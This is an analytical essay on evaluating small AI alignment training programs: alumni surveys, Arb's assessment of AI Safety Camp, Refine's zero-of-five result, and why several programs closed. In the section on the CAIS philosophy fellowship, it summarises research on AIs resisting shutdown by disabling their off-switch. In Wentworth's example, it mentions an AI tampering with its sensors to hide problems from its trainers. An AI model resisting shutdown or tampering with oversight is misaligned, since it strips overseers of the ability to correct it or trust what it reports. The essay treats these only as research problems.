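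Posts and papers are easier to check, but their number depends heavily on when someone counts them. In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey, between 64% and 83% of respondents in each of the four cohorts numbered 6.0 to 7.1 had published since the program, compared with 40% and 33% in the next two. The drop is probably mostly because the newest cohorts had had less time, although each cohort had only 10 to 20 respondents. MATS mostly supports experimental work, so an equally early count of theorists' work would probably miss even more of what they eventually produce.

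Counts of later jobs combine different outcomes. AI Safety Camp reports that its alumni took 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. Its list of positions includes one at OpenAI, although the organisers consider work there harmful on balance. A job count is also a poor measure for agent foundations, which has few employers. A theorist living on a small grant may be doing what a program's organisers hoped for, or may have failed to find a job.

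Later grants mainly show what funders wanted to pay for. Projects that began at the camp received about $1.4 million, and 65% of that went to two of them. One produced policy proposals for high-risk AI, and the other argued that artificial general intelligence cannot be controlled. Bounded Rationality and Pessimistic Agents, the two projects whose names most clearly suggest theory about agents, together received $33,000, about 2% of the total.

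Two programs can also count the same success. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without it, while Linda Linsefors has cited his publications as evidence of what AI Safety Camp alumni go on to do. If he needed both programs, Apollo would not exist if he had missed either one, so both may deserve full credit. But a donor who adds up the two programs' claims will count Apollo twice.

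Adam Shimi chose to measure Refine by the new agendas it produced. New agendas are the outcome closest to what an incubator is supposed to produce, but they are also the hardest to recognise. A commenter on *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) pointed out that many alignment researchers consider most of some colleagues' work approximately useless, or even harmful. A judge who thinks this about an agenda may struggle to see that the newcomer pursuing it is good at research.

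### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, published in January 2024, is the most substantial evaluation of any program in this history. The camp's organisers commissioned and paid for it because, Linsefors explained, they had too few staff to do a proper follow-up study and wanted to test their own beliefs about the camp. Arb surveyed former participants and also traced their later careers, because a survey would miss people who didn't answer. It estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers. If the same rate held for the ninth edition, about 7 to 13 of its 130 participants would become researchers.

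Arb looked for people whose involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp. As Thomas-Walters notes, Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, so even those whose involvement rose "may not have needed AISC" to enter the field. The 5–10% figure therefore estimates the camp's effect only if few of them would have become researchers anyway.

The organisers had also told donors that the camp produced one new researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. They described this result as preliminary, so it is not necessarily Arb's final estimate. The cost per new researcher is the spending per participant divided by the share of participants who become researchers. If the $12,000 figure goes with the 10% rate and the $30,000 figure with the 5% rate, the camp spent about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. Its later budgets give quite different costs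 per new researcher at the same rates.

| Edition | Spending per participant | Cost per researcher at 10% | Cost per researcher at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget plan of early 2024, with 130 people | $450 | $4,500 | $8,900 |
| Eleventh edition with full stipends, for 150 people | $2,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The budget edition appears more than four times as efficient only because the calculation assumes that stipends and extra support make no difference. If half of the new researchers would have entered the field without the camp, every cost in the table doubles. The table also leaves out the volunteers' time, 1,200 to 2,400 hours for each new researcher.

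Most of the criticism concerned Arb's independence. One commenter thought people can very rarely criticise a client strongly in public. Linsefors replied that the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it reported, and that she and Remmelt Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence it. The commenter thought this helped only a little, since people still feel indebted to whoever has paid them, and Arb had other potential clients watching. Ellen agreed there was a conflict of interest. He said Arb had given the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but that another Arb member had taken part in early editions of the camp. He thought this was enough reason to take the report "with a grain of salt".

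AI Safety Camp also lists Arb among the organisations that came out of conversations at the camp, and counts two of Arb's founders among its alumni. The camp therefore hired an organisation it counts among its own successes to assess its results. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Thomas-Walters credits the camp with being the only program in her audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least flattering estimate. A supporter of the camp also asked who else would have paid for an assessment.

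Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested a less flattering reason for the camp's openness, that it had trouble raising money and needed the evidence. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may reassure Coefficient Giving, but they don't help other donors or people deciding where to apply.

Thomas, the commenter who argued against saving the camp, thought Arb should have estimated the value of alumni's research instead of counting researchers, because he believed a few researchers produce most of the value in the field. Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how important the camp had been to them, and expected the results in a second report. These interviews would cover the people who matter most on Thomas's view, but would still rely on their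 guesses about how their lives would have gone without the camp.

His objection is especially strong for theory. If one of 200 participants founds a useful line of research and 15 others take ordinary research jobs, the founder makes up only one-sixteenth of the count. But to give the founder more weight, Arb would have had to decide which theoretical research was valuable, and researchers who know the subject well still disagree about that.

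### Who answers, and what they can know

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and received 72 responses, far more than any of the small programs could get. The response rate was 46%, which implies that MATS asked about 157 people. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently. The share among everyone asked would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

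Surveying people who are already in the field creates a different problem, because it leaves out everyone who attended a program and then did something else. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that training and outreach are effective, partly because Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety and over 60% named a specific project among the most important influences on their path. Suppose 180 of 300 people did so. The survey result would be the same whether those projects had reached 600 people in total, 30% of whom ended up in the survey, or 6,000, of whom 3% did.

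Respondents also have to guess what they would have done otherwise. In the MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure combines two quite different answers, and someone could honestly say "possibly" about almost any event in their past. The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. This suspicion is reasonable, but in agent foundations, a person willing to work unpaid might still have had no mentor without the program.

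A program can also help people start sooner. Kidd said MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that 10% of surveyed alumni thought it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. One alumnus of AI Safety Camp guessed he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later without it. A survey that records only whether someone became a researcher would miss this effect, which could matter a lot if powerful AI is close.

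Even if a program brings in someone who would never otherwise have entered the field, the field may not gain a researcher. Thomas-Walters points out that if an alumnus takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, the program has only changed who does the work. She cites an estimate that research programs will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and managers. Theorists compete for fewer jobs, but they do compete for grants. A new theorist who wins a grant may displace another applicant, unless the winning proposal persuades a funder to spend more on theory.

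### What zero out of five means

Shimi judged that none of Refine's five participants had met his target, which is the worst figure any of these programs has published. We can infer little from this about how well such an incubator would work if someone ran it again.

Suppose each participant independently has the same chance p of success. The probability that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵. A program with a success rate of 10%, which would be excellent if success meant a new research agenda, would score zero in five 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% one-sided confidence, one sets (1 − p)⁵ equal to 0.05. This gives

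p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

So Refine's result is compatible with any true success rate up to about 45%. A larger group would have been much more informative.

| True success rate | Chance of zero in 5 people | Chance of zero in 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 45% | 5% | Practically zero |

Shimi would have needed 29 participants, or almost six cohorts, with no successes to rule out a 10% success rate with the same confidence. If someone counted Tamsin Leake's agenda as a success, the result would be one out of five, which is still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (two-sided 95% interval).

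The real uncertainty is greater still, because the five results were not independent. Any mistake in Shimi's recruiting or teaching affected all five. The results are therefore better evidence about the version of Refine he ran than about incubators in general.

Refine's zero and the camp's 5–10% also aren't comparable, because Arb counted people who became researchers, a much looser standard than Shimi's. Given its participants' later careers, Refine's figure would have been well above zero by Arb's standard, and perhaps almost none of the camp's new researchers would have met Shimi's.

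### A better evaluation

Thomas-Walters proposes a design that uses information most programs already have. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and accepts those with at least 70. People who scored 69 are probably about as good as those who scored 71. If 40% of the people just above the cutoff are doing research two years later, compared with 25% of those just below it, the program probably caused most of the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and others have used it to study early-career science grants and a startup accelerator.

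It works only if scores near the line are fairly uninformative, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. Their average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, and one of the two people who did best had initially seemed below average. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) found that application information explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated only people MATS had accepted, which would make applications look less informative than they are.

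Rejected applicants are still an imperfect comparison group. LawrenceC knew of people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program turned them down. If rejection discourages people, a program can appear to help its participants partly because it has harmed the applicants it rejected. Rejected applicants may also join another program, in which case the comparison measures the difference between the two programs rather than how much either adds to the field.

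The design also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, because a comparison near the cut-off would never include them. A commenter who had worked with the training program ML4Good said that it ran its courses mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, since those three often had more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people were also the most likely to succeed without help. This is less convincing for agent foundations than for machine learning, because even a very talented mathematician has few other ways into the field.

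A program for theorists should also set several targets in advance. These could include participants still working on alignment, finding a problem of their own, producing a result that other people use, and starting a new agenda. With these targets, Shimi could have reported that Refine failed to produce new agendas and shown how it did on the other three.

Thomas-Walters would check after 18 months whether people were working full-time on AI safety, with publications as a second measure. Kidd said that MATS's most important results typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Theoretical work takes longer, so it would be better to check after two years and again after five. After two years, an evaluator could see who had stayed in the field, and after five, whose ideas other researchers had taken up. Refine's participants will reach five years in October 2027. Evaluators could easily use public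 profiles to see who had stayed, but they would have to ask people about unpublished theoretical work.

Experts from several agendas should also judge the work blind, with pieces by rejected applicants mixed in. In a field as small as agent foundations, some experts will still recognise the author from the ideas. Mentors are a poor substitute because they know whom they taught. In the MATS analysis, mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate the fellow highly on all of them. Outside experts would also disagree with one another. LawrenceC mentions that even an experimental paper, on adversarial training, received scores of 3, 5 and 9 from its first three reviewers. An evaluator should therefore publish the spread of ratings as well as the average.

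Kidd objected to randomly choosing among good applicants, since MATS's mentors volunteer their time and want the best people they can find. He also thought artificial general intelligence might be only a few years away, so weakening even one cohort could be a significant loss. Thomas-Walters answered that her design avoids this problem because it uses decisions that programs have already made. Programs would need applicants' consent, or another sound legal basis, to reuse their scores.

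Small programs have too few participants to measure their effect alone. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who become researchers, an evaluator would need about 430 people in each group. All the Iliad Intensive's participants up to August 2026 would make up less than a sixth of one group. Several programs would have to agree on the same targets and combine their data. The combined data would show whether such programs help on average, but not which one is best.

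These programs could still start following up with rejected applicants for very little money. One commenter suggested paying each of them $50 to say what they were doing now. Dovetail turned down 11 people for its first fellowship, so asking all of them would cost $550. Iliad turned down 24 of the 40 applicants for its April course, so asking them would cost $1,200. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

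## Why some programs stopped after one or two cohorts

Of eleven small programs that have trained people in alignment theory, five have closed and the other six were active in 2026. One that closed was a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco.

| Program | Run by | Years and cohorts | Length | Funder | Stated reason for stopping or changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
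| MIRI's summer program | MIRI and CFAR | 2015–19, five cohorts | Two to three weeks | Probably MIRI | None |
| AIRCS workshops | MIRI and CFAR | 2018–20, at least 16 workshops | Four or five days | MIRI | None that is clear |
| MIRIx | Local volunteers | 2014–24, no cohorts | No fixed length | MIRI | None |
| Refine | Shimi, at Conjecture | 2022, one cohort | Three months | LTFF | Effort needed, MATS's success, Shimi's own research |
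| Philosophy fellowship | CAIS | 2023, one cohort | Seven months | Open Philanthropy | None |
| AI Safety Camp | Linsefors, Ellen and others | Since 2018, eleven editions | Now about three months, part-time | LTFF, later various donors | Lost staff for lack of money |
| Prague summer school | A team in Prague | Since 2018, six editions | Four days | Unclear | None for its turn towards current AI systems |
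| ALTER's theory project, now CORAL | Kosoy and Manheim | Since 2022, individual hires | Open-ended | Future Fund, then Lightspeed, ARIA and others | More guidance after the first hire disappointed |
| Dovetail | Altair, later with Harwood | Since 2024, three cohorts | Ten weeks to three months, longer for some | LTFF, then ARIA | Extensions depended on money |
| Iliad's training | Gietelink Oldenziel and staff | Since January 2026, several groups | Four weeks to three months | Unclear | Longer fellowships, to allow substantial research |
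| AFFINE | Bagiński and others | 2026, one cohort so far | One month | A private funder | No money for the year-long fellowship |

Only Refine and the philosophy fellowship ended after a single cohort. MIRI's programs lasted between two and ten years. Shimi is the only organiser who fully explained a closure, so any account of the other four is partly guesswork.

### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

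The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) thought AI safety was full of imprecise concepts and that philosophers were the right people to clarify them. It offered philosophy PhD students and postdocs a $60,000 grant, a housing stipend and coverage of their student fees for full-time work from January to August 2023 (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). About a dozen philosophers took part. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers, including the philosophers Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves and the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah.

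Some of the fellows worked on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that expects a value of 10 from finishing its task and 3 from being switched off has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 15, it has a reason to press the switch itself. They could try to make the two values equal, but the value of the task changes whenever the AI finds a better plan. Elliott Thornley wrote a draft with three theorems showing how this difficulty follows from fairly ordinary assumptions about an agent's preferences. Simon Goldstein's draft on "shutdown-seeking AI" explored giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would try to switch itself off if it escaped control. Thornley also criticized the argument, now part of Iliad's course, that an agent must behave as if it had a utility function or risk losing out.

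Center for AI Safety (2023) reports that by the end of the year, the philosophy fellows had produced 21 papers, started two books and three conference workshops, and begun a special issue of a leading journal, which received more than 30 submissions. They produced nearly two papers per fellow, while Dovetail's first cohort wrote none. But the philosophers had more than twice as long and already knew how to write philosophy papers. Several of their papers were still drafts, and the count doesn't show whether technical researchers used any of them.

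The Philosophy Fellowship was expensive. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, which also paid for a workshop and competition prizes. If the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, it would have cost about $119,000 per fellow.

Before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) began its philosophy fellowship, a PhD student who wasn't sure they could take seven months off that year asked whether it would run again. Oliver Zhang replied in the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that this would probably depend partly on the results, and that if all went well CAIS would be "excited to run this again next year". The plans CAIS published for 2024 covered biological risks, international coordination and research for safety standards, but did not mention a second cohort. *CAIS Field Building* now lists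 the fellowship under past projects and gives no reason. CAIS was still interested in fellowships, since it advertised a new one in San Francisco for the summer of 2026, partly to give people room to move their research towards AI.

### Money, length and background

None of the organisers who closed a program blamed a lack of money. MIRI had plenty of money in 2020, and Shimi did not give a lack of funding as a reason. CAIS may have had no further grant for philosophers, but this is a guess.

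Organisers have cited a lack of funding as the reason some programs never started, including the mentorship program Kosoy planned for 2025 and AFFINE's year-long fellowship. A lack of funding also nearly ended AI Safety Camp. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* reports that in June 2023 the camp froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. The organisers then published the appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and by the end of April 2024 they had announced a tenth edition.

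For the eleventh, Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, gave donors a list of what each amount would pay for.

| Amount raised | What the camp could do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Help 10 projects, without a full program |
| $40,000 | Hold the camp, with 25 projects |
| $70,000 | Pay a third organiser and hold 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Pay stipends for 40 projects |

The appeal for AI Safety Camp 11 raised $45,115. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists 27 projects from January to April 2026, about as many as the organisers had promised for that amount. The maximum cost of one philosopher at CAIS would have paid for more than 70 projects at $1,600 each. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 for the next camp. That appeal had raised nothing by late January 2026, about six weeks before its deadline, and it is unclear whether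 it later reached the minimum.

The camp has survived on very little money because its organisers worked for low pay and its volunteers worked for free. A program that houses people in London can't run on so little. But Refine closed even though it had funding, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

When a program runs out of money, someone has usually decided not to fund it, and that decision may come from doubts, fair or not, about the program's quality or leaders. Oliver Habryka, for example, decided not to fund AI Safety Camp when he doubted its research leads. A commenter on *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* thought the camp could be fundable if Linsefors and Ellen were not running it.

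Short programs can also continue past two cohorts. The Prague school, which takes only four days, has run six times, while the philosophy fellowship, the longest cohort program in the table, ran once.

The time newcomers need to learn the background also does not explain the closures well. Altair's newcomers spent most of their time on this, and he extended his fellowship in response. Iliad now teaches a course that can lead into its research fellowship. Shimi would have taught the background faster, but he did not give slow learning as a reason to stop. The philosophers at CAIS already had years of relevant training. Slow onboarding does help explain why some of these programs produced few results.

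### Supervision and missed targets

Several organisers have reported a shortage of supervision. Altair could not follow four projects at once, ALTER wanted a research manager it couldn't afford, and Iliad used its fellows as teachers. All three kept going, so the shortage has mostly limited how many people a program can train well. The camp avoids the problem by letting little-known researchers lead projects, and AFFINE avoids it by having participants teach each other.

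Good mentors are sometimes willing to return. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports that, in a survey of the program's mentors, eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again.

A program with only one mentor is more vulnerable. When Shimi decided to do something else, nobody at Refine was ready to replace him. Dovetail had the same weakness in its first round but has since gained a second leader. CORAL still depends heavily on Kosoy.

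Refine also missed its target, and Shimi said the effort needed to hit it was one reason for stopping. ALTER's first hire did not work out as hoped, and Altair's first fellows produced no papers, but both organisations changed their methods and tried again. CAIS stopped its program even though its philosophers had produced a great deal.

How hard a program's target is to meet probably affects whether it continues. AFFINE told donors that its year-long fellows would very likely produce no clearly promising research. Its organisers would be disappointed mainly if the program failed to produce people who deeply understand the alignment problem. That target is more realistic than a radically new agenda after three months, but it is also harder to check. Organisers with such a target will seldom have to conclude that they failed, which may help a program continue whether or not it works.

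### Larger programs and competing priorities

Shimi said that MATS was already doing a great job of producing conceptual researchers. This can't explain why MIRI's summer program and workshops stopped, because MATS did not exist yet. It probably doesn't explain why CAIS stopped its program either, since MATS mostly supports experimental work. Dovetail, Iliad and AFFINE all started training people when MATS was already well established.

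Linsefors argued that MATS makes the camp unnecessary only if the most talented newcomers are the only ones who matter and MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first condition but found the second absurd. She also pointed out that some people attend the camp and later get into MATS, which she took as evidence that the camp supports people MATS does not yet recognise. They might have got in eventually without the camp, but a participant from 2022 agreed that MATS could not have replaced it for them.

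MATS may have made it easier for Shimi to leave, because he could expect others to do similar work, but his preference for research seems more important. No other organiser in the table has given that reason, but every closure fits a broader explanation, which is that the organisers had other work to do. Training was not the main work of MIRI, Conjecture or CAIS. In 2023 CAIS was also publishing technical research, advising governments, preparing a textbook and giving about 200 researchers access to its computers. An organisation like this can drop a training program and move the staff to its other projects.

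AI Safety Camp, AFFINE and Iliad exist largely to run programs and events, so little of each organisation would remain if it stopped running them. At Dovetail and CORAL, newcomers work on questions that the leaders, Altair and Kosoy, want answered anyway, so the two don't have to choose between research and training as sharply as Shimi did. The Prague school is a partial exception, because people connected with it have research jobs, but a four-day event is easier to combine with other work than a three-month incubator.

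This explanation is an inference from thin evidence. The five closures came from only three organisations, and with eleven programs it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. Several of the continuing programs are very new and may still close. Refine would have counted as a continuing program in September 2022.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

Funders and participants may also prefer work that shows results quickly, which would put theory at a disadvantage everywhere. John Wentworth makes the fullest case for this in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped that alignment researchers would come to agree on the right problems and then make faster progress. By December 2024 he had basically given up that hope, because he thought most of them had settled on easy problems.

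His example of Alice and Bob illustrates how funding could cause this. Suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Every six months, funders renew the grants of people with visible progress, who make up 20% of those working on hard problems and 60% of those working on easy ones. After two renewals, two people are left on hard problems and 18 on easy ones. This can happen even if the funders don't prefer easy problems.

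Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems without pressure from funders. He imagines a newcomer, Carol, who wants to get an AI to report what it knows. She notices that the AI might tamper with its sensors, in which case the people training it could not tell anything was wrong. She briefly wonders whether a method could work without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that future AIs will solve the hard part. Wentworth believes that if someone refuted this justification, she would find another.

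This habit is recognisable, but the theory is hard to test because a researcher with good reasons for choosing a tractable problem may give the same justification as one who is avoiding a hard problem.

Wentworth describes a similar bias at AI companies. The head of a company that wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever theory of the risks seems most compatible with that goal, so the company's official view of safety reflects its plans as much as the evidence.

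He mainly blamed recruitment, because many newcomers came through effective altruism clubs at universities and, in his view, lacked the technical skill to see how to approach the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit physicists instead and give them a community of their own, so that they would not adopt the existing field's priorities. The people he met at the first ILIAD conference seemed to him to be making progress on hard problems.

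Even people connected with that conference disagreed about the essay. According to one reviewer, Kosoy liked it, while Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth made little effort to understand the work he was criticising. The reviewer added that the field was growing every year, including many agent-foundations approaches. He or she also repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. This is true, but less reassuring if those few depend on funders who can't recognise their progress.

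A more sympathetic reviewer found the essay's account of avoidance insightful but disagreed that researchers must always aim directly at the hard problem. People with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity. Results on easier problems can also turn out to be steps towards the hard one, and nobody can reliably predict which will.

Wentworth's argument does not explain the closures very well. The philosophy fellowship produced 21 papers within the year, which should have helped it stay open if impatience for results was the reason it closed. Shimi left Refine for research he considered more fundamental, and at least three programs with a strong interest in theory have started since 2024.

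This explanation better fits the changes inside programs that continued. The Prague school no longer lists agency as a separate topic. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows worked more on present-day machine learning than the previous year's fellows and produced more publishable work. These changes have other possible causes, since current models offer far more to study than those of 2018, and the 2024 PIBBSS fellows were also more senior on average.

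AFFINE provides the most direct evidence that the pressure does not come only from funders. Its participants had a month with no required output and still drifted towards work they could show others. In a comment on AFFINE's proposal, Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several AI safety organisations, said that pressure to produce measurable results had harmed their own research. Tanwisuth wanted to keep the experimental programs and have separate ones for exploratory work. This seems a better remedy than Wentworth's if both kinds of research are valuable, although someone would still have to judge whether the exploratory work was making progress.

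### One cohort as an experiment

Stopping after one cohort can be a sensible decision. Altair's single team at AI Safety Camp helped him decide to start a fellowship, and Iliad ran one six-week residency before moving to three-month fellowships. Refine was too small to measure how often an incubator succeeds, but Shimi could still learn what to change about his recruiting and teaching, and he also learned that he would rather do research.

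A trial is more useful to others if the organiser says beforehand what would justify a second round and explains the decision afterwards. Shimi did most of this. CAIS said repeating its fellowship would probably depend on the results, announced results that looked good, and then didn't repeat it. An organisation that wants to pay philosophers to work on alignment can't tell whether CAIS found a fault in the idea or had other plans.

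The organisers of AI Safety Camp warned that a program is hard to restart once the people running it have moved on. A new team can copy the timetable and application form, but it has to learn for itself which mentors are reliable and which kinds of applicant do better than expected. People waiting for a later round, perhaps including the PhD student who wrote to CAIS, also lose their chance.

Programs that last can train their own future leaders. Robert Kralisch led a camp team in 2023 and later became coordinator of the camp's conceptual and technical projects, according to the camp's Manifund page, while Linsefors took a break. Dovetail's second leader was one of its first fellows. Some Refine participants also went on to run organisations, but Shimi announced the program's end only a few weeks after they finished, before any of them had much chance to take over.
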